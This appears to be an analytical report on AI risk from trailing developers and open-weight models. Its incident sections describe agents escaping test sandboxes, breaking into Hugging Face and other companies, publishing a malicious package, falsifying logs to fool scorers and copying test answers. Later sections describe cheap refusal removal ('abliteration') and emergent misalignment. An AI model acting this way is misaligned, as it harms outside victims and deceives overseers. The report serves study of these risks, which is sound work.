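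A longer interval between Moonshot's major models would make the forecasts too early. Based on the trend up to July, scaling01 expected Moonshot to match Mythos Preview in late December 2026, between eight and nine months after Mythos Preview's release. If Moonshot's next major model came a year after Kimi K3, it would arrive about 15 months after Mythos Preview. Another Chinese company could match Mythos Preview sooner. On November 23, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says performs as well as models three or four times the size.

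The lag also depends on what the leaders do. Chinese developers rely partly on US technology, including smuggled chips and distillation of US models, as tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. They argue that policymakers should ask how large the gap would be if US companies slowed down. Without new US models to learn from, Chinese developers might slow down too, though probably by less than US companies.

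### Russia, Iran and North Korea

The AISI and CAISI evaluations above cover only US and Chinese models, so these three states have no measured lag comparable to the Chinese figures. Sberbank chief Herman Gref estimates that Russia is half a year behind China. If China is four to eight months behind the United States, that would put Russia roughly 10 to 14 months behind the United States. Outsiders with enough hardware could check at least part of his estimate by running CAISI's public benchmarks on GigaChat 3.5 Ultra.

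Russian developers train some models from scratch, but these are much smaller than the leading Chinese ones. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than six times as many as GigaChat 3.5 Ultra and 35 times as many as the model that Yandex announced in September. Size is only a rough guide to ability, as Z.ai's claim for GLM-5.4 suggests. T-Bank, a large private bank, built its T-pro 2.0 model on Alibaba's Qwen 3, which is cheaper than training from scratch.

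A state in this position need not be further behind than the best open-weight model. TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since published Kimi K3's weights under a licence that permits modification. The licence requires some businesses to sign a separate agreement or display Moonshot's branding, but it exempts internal use, which would presumably include a ministry running the model for its own staff. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes, about the combined memory of 20 Nvidia H200 chips. Even a heavily sanctioned state could probably get that many, but it would have much more trouble getting the tens of thousands needed to run thousands of copies.

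Developers also need time to start using a model after they download it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes the lag between release dates from the time a particular actor needs to switch to a new model, and both from the moment someone deploys it. A developer that downloaded Kimi K3 on release and spent six months adapting it would have a system about 11 months behind the frontier, close to Gref's estimate for Russia. If Chinese companies slow down or stop publishing their weights, the states that depend on them will fall further behind.

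Much less is known about Iran and North Korea. Iran presented a prototype of a national AI platform in March 2025, but the platform could run on weights developed elsewhere. North Korea has no publicly known model that outsiders could test. Either state could in principle be about a year behind by using Chinese weights, or much further behind if it lacks the engineers or hardware to use them.

### How much difference does a lag make to the risk?

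A lag reduces a trailing developer's risk by shortening the time it has a dangerous system. The figures below are invented and only illustrate the arithmetic.

Suppose the leader reaches a dangerous level of ability today and runs a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each month for 24 months, which adds up to 2.4%. A less careful developer reaches the same level 8 months later and runs a 0.3% risk each month for the remaining 16 months. That adds up to 4.8%, or two thirds of the combined risk. Now suppose the world's defences have improved by then, and only one in five of the second developer's failures gets past them. That developer's risk drops to 0.96%, and its share of the total to about 29%.

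| Lag in months | Trailing developer's risk | Share of total | Share if one failure in five gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.0% | 71% | 33% |
| 8 | 4.8% | 67% | 29% |
| 14 | 3.0% | 56% | 20% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 33% | 9% |

The difference between a four-month and an eight-month lag hardly matters in this example. The trailing developer accounts for more of the risk than the leader unless its lag exceeds 16 months or defences stop most of its failures. The lag matters even less over a longer period. Over five years, a developer eight months behind would account for 72% of the total risk before allowing for defences.

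The calculation assumes each developer's monthly risk stays constant. If the risk rises as systems become more capable, the trailing developer's share is smaller, because the leader spends the final months with a more dangerous system. If most of the danger comes in the first months, before a developer has learned to handle such a system, the trailing developer's share is larger, because it goes through those months too.

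## Whose models have acted against instructions in practice?

In the most serious known incidents, all from 2026, US companies' models broke into other organisations' computers during hacking tests. In the best-documented case from a trailing developer, which was much milder, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got onto the internet during a test and looked up the answers. This contrast is only limited evidence that the risk is confined to the frontier, because the US companies also test the most, disclose the most and have the most capable models.

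### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent. In the test, ExploitGym, a model must find a weakness in a program and write a working attack on it. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated environment to keep them off the internet.

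The isolation failed on July 8. Agents (copies of the models, each with its own task) began leaving messages for one another in a shared software store and used a flaw in it to get online. Over the next five days, they found login credentials that people had left exposed on the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They gained administrator-level access to parts of those systems and copied some private data and four private code repositories.

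Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI for METR and the research group Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined anyway.

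Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, an alert about strange activity inside OpenAI's network led its staff to investigate. They linked the activity to the intrusion on July 20, 12 days after the agents first got online.

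OpenAI had missed earlier chances to catch this. In May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and getting internet access they were not supposed to have. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff let the test continue. On July 5, after an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken over the software store. It took the store offline, fixed the flaws it knew of and resumed hacking tests on July 7. After the attack on Hugging Face had ended, a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports.

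The known harm was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no tampering with its public models and datasets. The company rebuilt the affected machines and advised users to replace their access tokens. The Decoder reported that the agents also compromised credentials on four other platforms, and that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised what had happened.

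Hugging Face investigated the break-in with a trailing developer's model. Its staff first tried leading companies' hosted models, which refused to process the attack logs because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. The argument for confinement assumes that the leaders' stronger systems will help contain models that escape from weaker developers. In this case the model escaped from a leader, and the leaders' safeguards hindered the victim's investigation. AI companies could fix that by giving trusted defenders less restricted access, but they would have to do so before the next incident.

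OpenAI blames an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew in other agents. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI also found that its training had rewarded similar behaviour by mistake. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original found a way to copy it and earned full credit. Similar cheating became more common over the training runs that produced the research model. OpenAI's own training therefore strengthened misalignment in the narrow sense.

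OpenAI maintains that the agents went to Hugging Face for solutions to their tasks, but the independent investigators, Wijk and colleagues, think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' data showed a clear interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small successful falsifications. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on, but it is unclear whether OpenAI and the investigators are describing the same logs. They agree that the agents were overwhelmingly trying to deceive the scorer, not human reviewers. The falsification is still worrying because people use the same kind of record to supervise AI systems.

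### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30, after searching 141,006 old test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet. It found a fourth in August while gathering records for METR, and assessed the incidents in September. In each of these tests, the company asked Claude to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left a connection open.

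| Model | What it did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software | 15 systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security firm's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target | It copied user data in bulk and deleted records |
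| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated outside accounts | It stopped when it recognised that they were real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic's preliminary view is that this was no worse than the other three |

The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January and went unnoticed for about seven months. None of the instructions listed which systems were off limits, so the models went against Anthropic's intentions more clearly than against its written instructions.

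In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept stating in its reasoning that the internet it could see was part of the simulation. By September, Anthropic had changed its explanation, concluding that this reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and added clearer signs that the surroundings were real. The model mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model may have stopped by luck, since it kept attacking in most of its reruns.

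These experiments are better evidence than the models' written reasoning, and they make it harder to attribute everything to a badly configured test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case that also weakens that explanation. UK AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions on the live internet. AISI later described one of these actions as an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust.

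Much less is public about Meta and Google. A Meta spokesperson confirmed on August 5 that one of its models had hacked into another company's systems during a security test, according to a CNN report quoted by Willison (2026). *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (衡宇, 2026) reports that Meta was working with the evaluation company Irregular and that the test environment was misconfigured. Irregular also built the tests in Anthropic's four incidents, so five of the known cases occurred in one contractor's environments. Google has also confirmed that its models entered real companies' systems during tests.

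### Kimi K3 and the missing answers

Frontier Security, a US start-up, was testing how well Kimi K3 could perform defensive security tasks. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) describes how the model explored its environment and found that it could reach GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It downloaded the test's files from there and searched them for solutions. The company's researchers noticed, and nobody outside the test was harmed.

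Early reports suggested that Kimi K3 had escaped from the British government. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) referred to a testing environment belonging to AISI, but Insurance Journal (2026) makes clear that Frontier ran the test independently, using software that AISI provides for free. AISI called Frontier's account "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said that users are responsible for configuring the software. Frontier replied that it had used the default settings unchanged, according to 衡宇. Both can be right. The open connection was a fault in the test, whoever was responsible for it, but the model used that connection to copy the answers.

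Moonshot did not immediately comment, so there is no developer's explanation to compare with OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Frontier attributes the incident to Kimi K3's lack of the guardrails found in other advanced models. The incident is weak evidence for that, since several US models with reduced safeguards did far worse. Frontier also warned that any capable model with similar access would look for such leaks, according to The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026). A fair comparison would require testing several models in the same leaky environment. Frontier has a point about availability, because anyone can download and run Kimi K3, whereas OpenAI could lock away the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

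Alibaba's ROME agent may be another Chinese case. It reportedly took unauthorised actions during training, which would make it more like the early warnings at OpenAI than what happened with Kimi K3.

### How similar was the behaviour?

Kimi K3 and the US models all looked for unintended ways to get a result in testing. OpenAI's agents were also trying to cheat on a test when they entered Hugging Face. This suggests that the tendency to cheat isn't confined to the frontier, which is unsurprising because any developer that rewards models for completing tasks can accidentally reward cheating.

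The incidents do not show that Kimi K3 would attack somebody to achieve a goal. The connection was open and the answers were public, so it could get them without breaking in. The simulated attack it completed for UK AISI and CAISI suggests that it can do some of what the US models did, but whether it would do so without being instructed to is unknown.

Frontier developers' greater resources evidently did not prevent serious accidents. OpenAI had monitoring tools, staff on call and at least three warnings, but still learned of the break-in after the victim did. However, people regained control in every known case, and all the US incidents happened in tests with reduced safeguards. OpenAI found that using the instructions and software that accompany its commercial products could make its models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside their task. A developer running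 downloaded weights gets that protection only if it builds something similar.

### Why the incidents don't give a rate for each developer

It is tempting to count incidents and conclude that Anthropic's models are more dangerous than Moonshot's. But the number of reported incidents depends on more than how often a model misbehaves:

Reported incidents = runs × rate of misbehaviour per run × chance that someone notices × chance that they publish

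Only the second factor describes the model. Some invented figures show how far the others can distort the comparison:

| | Runs | Misbehaviour | Actual incidents | Noticed | Published, if noticed | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 80% | 100% | 8 |
| Developer B | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 20% | 50% | 1 |

Developer A reports eight times as many incidents, although Developer B's models misbehave ten times as often.

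Even Anthropic, which has published some of the missing numbers, has no single rate. Its first search covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one in every 23,500 runs. Its later search covered roughly 481 million records of many kinds and found four incidents involving seven runs, or about one run per 69 million records. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The rate depends almost entirely on how often a model encounters situations that prompt the behaviour, and that frequency differs between developers.

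It is also unclear how to count incidents. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident, or as about 700 if each agent counts separately. The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) notes that no direct harm occurred, so a tally of harmful incidents would exclude Kimi K3.

Disclosure is the most uneven factor. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The report documents 44 incidents of agents cheating, overreaching or otherwise misbehaving, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. Those incidents are public because the four US companies agreed to take part, so a developer that refuses such a review will look safer than one that accepts it.

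Companies also decide how much to reveal and when. By July 29, Hugging Face had published a 23-page account of the break-in, while OpenAI had offered seven bullet points. Forlini (2026) complained about this difference in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI published a detailed report in August. OpenAI also had the right to redact non-public information from the independent investigation, though the investigators stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they disclosed.

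Accidents caused by isolated states' AI agents would be even harder to recognise. Hugging Face initially treated the break-in as the work of an attacker, and learned that it was an accident only because OpenAI came forward. If an AI agent belonging to a Russian or North Korean security service did the same thing, the victim would probably record it as another deliberate attack by that state. The service would have little reason to correct the mistake, and might not know that its agent was responsible.

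## Does safety training survive when someone else modifies an open-weight model?

Safety training often does not survive modification. Anyone can usually remove an open-weight model's refusals cheaply and with little loss of ability, and ordinary further training sometimes weakens them by accident. Researchers have barely tested whether a model without refusals is also more likely to escape human control.

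### What a derivative model inherits

A derivative model inherits its parent's abilities as well as its behaviour. The abilities come mostly from the first and most expensive stage of training, in which the model processes enormous amounts of text and code. Safety training comes later and is much smaller. It mainly changes which requests the model answers rather than what it knows, so a model that refuses to write malicious code can usually still write it.

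Refusals are therefore a thin layer over abilities the model still has. Kuo, Smith and Yadav recount in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) that earlier research traced refusal in chat models to a single pattern in their internal activity. Han and Takahashi report in *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) that more recent studies have found several such patterns. In either case, refusal depends on a small part of the model's activity, which someone with the weights can suppress on purpose and later training unrelated to safety can disturb by accident.

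A developer could instead leave dangerous material out of the first stage of training, so that people who modify the model can extract less of it. This might work for nerve agent chemistry. It would help much less against loss of control, because an escaping system would rely on programming and long-range planning, skills that customers pay for.

Some open-weight models are also less safe before anyone modifies them. *Automated draft from LLL* summarises an independent evaluation of Kimi K2.5, a predecessor of Kimi K3. The evaluators found that its abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but that it refused fewer dangerous requests and scored higher on misaligned behaviour.

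### Removing refusals on purpose

Removing safety training costs very little compared with training a model. In the same evaluation, which *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* dates to April 3, 2026, one tester used less than $500 of computing and about ten hours of work to cut Kimi K2.5's refusals on the test requests from 100% to 5%. The model kept its core abilities.

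Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured what removal exposes. They tested ten models from two families: Meta's Llama 3, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 0.5 to 72 billion. They stripped refusals in two ways, by further training and by editing the weights directly, a technique known as refusal ablation or "abliteration". Checking whether a model's plan for a real attack would work is dangerous in itself, so they combined two safer measurements:

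Effective dangerous capability = share of dangerous requests answered × share of related knowledge questions answered correctly

The 1,111 dangerous requests were about biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking. The knowledge questions came from a multiple-choice test of nearly 4,000 questions. Most of these are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them.

On the biology requests, the original Llama models typically complied less than 5% of the time, and the stripped models up to 95% of the time. The stripped models' knowledge barely changed, although further training made answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, with less damage to larger models. Refusal ablation made almost no difference to answer quality.

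The gap between the original models and those with their safety training removed grew with model size. The smallest Llama model answered about 55% of the biology questions correctly and the largest about 85%. Suppose, for simplicity, that both comply with 5% of dangerous requests before removal and 95% after. The combined measure multiplies accuracy by compliance. Both models score below 5% on it before removal, but afterward the smallest scores 52% and the largest 81%. A trailing developer that downloads a stronger model therefore depends more on the safety training that comes with it.

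These figures are only a proxy, since a model can pass a multiple-choice test and still give useless instructions. The toolkit also estimates the potential for misuse, which is what a person could get out of a model stripped of its safety training. That may differ from what the model would do unasked.

People already strip refusals from open-weight models on a large scale. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counted 3,471 original "uncensored" models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies that other people made so the models would be easier to run. New originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after an automated tool appeared in late 2025. Hobbyists probably made most of these, since models of 3 to 8 billion parameters are the most popular and Kimi K3 is hundreds of times larger. But a developer who wants a model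 without refusals may not need to make one, and deleting the original does not remove the copies.

### Can developers make safety training durable?

Two prominent defences try to make refusals survive further training. TAR simulates harmful training before the developer releases the model, so that its refusals are harder to remove later. SEAM links harmful and useful abilities, so that anyone who trains the model to be harmful also damages its general performance.

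In May 2026 Kuo and colleagues tested both defences by attacking the protected models with abliteration and another low-compute method, neither of which involves training. Before the attacks, the models answered fewer than 10% of harmful requests in most cases. Afterwards they answered between 16% and 96%, depending on the model, the defence and the test.

The high end of that range overstates what one modified model would do. Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 variants of the edit on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and counted a request as answered if any variant succeeded, whereas a developer would normally deploy a single version. When they chose one variant in advance, the share of requests answered fell from 96% to 84% for SEAM on one test and from 73% to 58% on another. For TAR, it fell from 26% to 6% on the second test, about the same as with no attack, but was still 30% on the first.

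TAR therefore offers some protection against an attacker who makes little effort, and SEAM offers little. Both defences also tended to make models worse at following ordinary instructions. Kuo and colleagues propose an extra stage of training against abliteration, and it reduced the success of these attacks by 10–20%. This helps, but it would not stop a ministry that had decided to remove the refusals.

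### Losing refusals by accident

A developer who wants to keep the parent model's refusals can still lose them. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models, a Llama with 1 billion parameters and a Mistral with 7 billion, on two general question-and-answer collections with no safety content. They repeated each run five times with different random seeds, which change only chance details of the training, and saved a version after each of five passes through the data. Including comparison runs, they tested 150 versions on 440 unsafe requests.

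After ordinary training, both models complied with substantially more unsafe requests, whichever dataset was used. After four passes through the same data, the Llama model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on the random seed. A developer that tests one version and then retrains the model with the same recipe therefore can't assume that the test result still holds.

In the comparison runs, Fraser and colleagues trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, and its refusals eroded much less. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from the new material rather than from retraining itself. A developer adapting a Chinese model to Persian military documents would be training it on a lot of new material, although this study used only English.

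A year later, three of the same researchers and a new colleague reached a more mixed conclusion. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that studies often use arbitrary training settings and so measure the safety of models nobody would use. They propose training each model towards a measurable goal and then testing the safety of the version that does best at it. When they did this with four small models, safety generally got worse in the first one or two passes through the training data and then recovered. The table compares some parent models with their most accurate derivatives.

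| Model and training task | Accuracy on the task | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, school mathematics | 46% → 68% | 5.1% → 6.9% |
| Llama 8B, science reasoning | 48% → 74% | 5.1% → 3.6% |
| Llama 1B, yes/no reading questions | 42% → 87% | 9.4% → 17.1% |
| Qwen 4B, school mathematics | 58% → 73% | 27.0% → 8.5% |
| Qwen 4B, multiple-choice science | 78% → 87% | 27.0% → 48.7% |

The last row is probably in large part a false alarm. Training on multiple-choice questions taught the Qwen model to answer almost everything, including the safety questions, with a single letter, and the automatic judge labelled many of those letters unsafe. Results also depend on the choice of test: after its mathematics training, Llama 8B was safer than its parent on one set of unsafe requests and less safe on another.

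The two papers also use different measures, which probably explains some of their disagreement. Fraser and colleagues counted any substantial help with an unsafe request, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues mostly counted answers that a classifier judged harmful. A model can fulfil an unsafe request harmlessly, for instance by writing a mild insult when asked for a vicious one.

Precautions during training have mixed results. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tried SafeLoRA, which limits how far further training can move a model away from its safety training. For Llama 8B on mathematics, it roughly halved the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On science reasoning, the most accurate SafeLoRA version lost four points of accuracy and gave more harmful answers than the model with ordinary training.

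Both of these studies trained their own derivatives. In November 2026, Han and Takahashi published an audit of models that other people had released on Hugging Face. They compared small Llama and Qwen derivatives with their parents on 15 public benchmarks and converted the results to scores out of 100. The Llama derivatives were 4.9 points less safe on average, with individual results ranging from 17.5 points less safe to 6.2 points safer. The four Qwen derivatives were no less safe on average, but they refused harmless requests much more often.

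The Llama average overstates the loss because the least safe of the eight models is the version from before Meta's instruction training, which never had the parent's safety training to lose. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points. A derivative whose makers had deliberately removed its refusals lost only 1.9 points, so either the removal partly failed or these benchmarks measure much besides refusals. Han and Takahashi also picked the models by hand for variety and good documentation, and deliberately included some unsafe ones, so their averages are not estimates for the typical derivative.

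Developers can restore lost refusals. Han and Takahashi extracted a small patch from each parent model and added it to the derivatives. Without retraining, this raised the Llama group's safety score by about 8.5 points, more than the group had lost. Accidental loss of refusals is therefore mainly a danger for developers who never test for it.

### Does losing refusals raise the risk of loss of control?

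Refusing harmful requests is different from not pursuing unintended aims, because a misaligned model may do harm that nobody asked for. If a security service removes a model's refusals so that it will write attack code, the model does what the service intended when it obeys, so it is not misaligned in the narrow sense. When Kimi K3 downloaded the answers to its test, there was no harmful request for it to refuse.

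There are still reasons to expect that removing a model's refusals increases misalignment risk. When one AI agent proposes an attack to others, as happened before the break-in at Hugging Face, agents that refuse will not join in. A model without refusals may also be more likely to obey malicious instructions hidden in a document. Removing refusals might change other behaviour as well. However, a model that complies with every request may also stop when its operators tell it to.

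In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained never to refuse a request. On 44 questions chosen to draw out malicious or unethical answers, 7% of its answers were misaligned. About half of these recommended suicide to people who had asked for help with an ordinary problem, and most of the others were unprompted insults or reckless instructions for dangerous activities. Nobody had trained the model to volunteer such answers, but they were confined to a few areas, and the model was not malicious in general.

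The same model was also less stable. Some kinds of harmless further training raised its misalignment score to as much as three times the original level, though the misalignment was still mostly in the same areas. Ordinary GPT-4o's score stayed below 1% after such training as long as its answers remained coherent. This matters for a trailing developer that downloads a stripped model and trains it on its own data.

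*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* examines models closer to what such a developer might use: two Qwen derivatives and three versions of Claude, all designed not to refuse requests. Both Qwen derivatives and one of the Claude models were "somewhat misaligned", and one of the Qwen derivatives, Jinx, was often egregiously misaligned. Training a model only to stop refusing did not avoid the problem, but training it to have a consistent character as well as to answer everything generally did. Removing refusals with little effort therefore probably causes more misalignment than removing them carefully.

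Editing the weights can have side effects too, even where it leaves answer quality intact. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) asked two models, each in its original form and with its refusals removed, to predict whether 60 Polish shares would rise or fall over 18 weeks. The original models made 10,800 decisions without refusing once, so the edit had no refusals to remove on this task. Yet the edited models predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 and 7.4 percentage points, and used fewer words expressing uncertainty. One became slightly less confident in its stated probabilities and the other more confident.

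This result comes from a single task, with models edited by a single supplier, and optimism is not the same as scheming. But a systematically optimistic agent could be more likely to continue when it should stop and ask. The result also shows that a developer can't assume the edited model differs from the original only in refusing less.

On this evidence, removing refusals makes some models somewhat worse in other ways. It is unknown how much more dangerous it makes an autonomous agent. Very few published experiments, if any, appear to measure deception, sabotage or resistance to shutdown before and after removal. Asking models provocative questions is a poor substitute, because a model that gives nasty advice may have no tendency to evade its operators.

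A method for better tests does exist. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, score a model separately on three factors and multiply the results:

Loss-of-control score = misaligned motive × harm-enabling capability × monitoring evasion

The motive factor covers tendencies such as self-preservation and power-seeking, but not refusals. Across 13 released models, the combined score correlated at 0.84 with how often the models failed in 400 simulated cases. GPT-5.2 failed much less often than Gemini 3 Pro despite similar capability, so capability alone did not explain the differences. Someone could test whether the motive factor changes by scoring the same model with and without its refusals.

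The simulated cases would be harder to interpret. In one, the agent's instructions are to keep a hidden copy of a malicious program. A model stripped of its safety training would fail by obeying, even if its aims are no worse than those of a model that refuses and passes. To distinguish obedience from misalignment, testers would have to leave the harmful act out of the instructions and see whether the model commits it anyway.

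## Can a developer make a copied model misaligned without meaning to?

A developer can make a copied model misaligned without meaning to, at least in experiments. Training a model on one bad habit can make it behave badly in general. A model can also pick up hidden traits from another model's outputs, or learn from bad examples that nobody noticed in its training data. There is much less evidence that any of this has made a system dangerous in practice. Frontier developers face the same problems.

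### One bad habit can spread

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not mention the flaws. Afterwards the model sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that it surprised experts whom Betley's team had surveyed before publishing.

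In control experiments, training on secure code had no such effect. On the original tests, training on the same flawed code also had no such effect when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. The flawed code alone therefore doesn't explain the change, and it seems to matter that the model was harming someone who trusted it.

Wang and colleagues got the same effect by training models on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and a careless developer is more likely to miss subtle errors. Rewarding models for wrong answers also made them misaligned, substantially more so if they had no refusal training.

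Wang and colleagues attribute this to the characters a model learns to imitate from its training text. Further training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, which also brings out their other habits. The researchers found a pattern inside GPT-4o that is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that a model can learn to give bad advice without becoming generally misaligned, but that general misalignment fits the training data better and is more stable. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that training may also damage a model's ability to keep its characters distinct.

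Cheating is more relevant to loss of control than bad answers are. Wang and colleagues trained models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks. These models scored zero for misalignment on the usual questions, but they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The researcher Owain Evans told 80,000 Hours about a similar result, in which a model that learned to cheat during training at Anthropic tried to sabotage safety research in a real codebase.

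### Models tuned for hacking or propaganda

None of these studies involved a model tuned for a security service, so the following is inference.

A hacking model's training examples would probably show an operator asking for attack code and the model supplying it. That is close to the control experiment in which the user asked for flawed code, so the broad effect should be weaker, though it may not be absent. Dubiński and colleagues retested models trained as in that control and found that, when a question had the same framing as the training examples, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time and GPT-4o only 0.3%. A hacking model would routinely receive requests with the same framing as its training examples.

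Propaganda looks riskier because a chatbot that gives false answers to citizens' honest questions is deceiving the person it is supposed to help, much like one that gives bad medical advice. The state wants those falsehoods, so they are not misalignment in the narrow sense, but it presumably doesn't want the same model to mislead its own officials. The effect could still be small if the falsehoods read like sincere belief instead of deceit.

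The form of the data may matter too. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that training on human-written web documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on artificial questions and answers made from the same content did. A ministry that trains a model on old newspaper articles may therefore run less risk than one that generates thousands of sample conversations, although sample conversations are the more obvious way to tune a chatbot.

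### Does ordinary training repair the damage?

Further training on good data removes most of the misalignment that standard tests can detect. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on flawed code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code. Afterwards, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well. A developer that keeps training a model on good data may therefore remove accidental misalignment without knowing it was there.

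Dubiński and colleagues found that some of the misalignment can survive out of sight. They asked models the same questions twice, once normally and once with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembled the original training on code. The results for GPT-4o were as follows:

| Training | Misaligned answers, normal format | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|
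| 20% flawed code, 80% helpful chat | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% flawed code, 10% helpful chat | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Flawed code, then 10,000 helpful chats | about 0.1% | 0.41% |

Training the model on helpful chats afterwards worked far better than mixing them in from the start, but it did not quite return the model to normal. Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern in DeepSeek-V3.1, the kind of large open-weight model that a trailing developer might download.

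### Hidden traits in another model's outputs

A developer that trains a model on another model's outputs may copy traits that it can't see in those outputs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers, then trained a "student" model on the rest. The student became more likely to choose cats when asked for its favourite animal. They called this subliminal learning.

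The transfer worked only if teacher and student started from the same base model. The numbers presumably contain traces of the teacher's particular weights, and those traces have little effect on a model with different weights.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their tests on open-weight models, it appeared when they used LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small add-on to the weights, but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when those instructions matched the ones used in its training and in 13% when there were none, compared with 9% before training. These results are good reasons not to expect hidden traits to spread through every distilled model. But a developer short of chips is especially likely to use LoRA and to keep the same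 opening instructions throughout.

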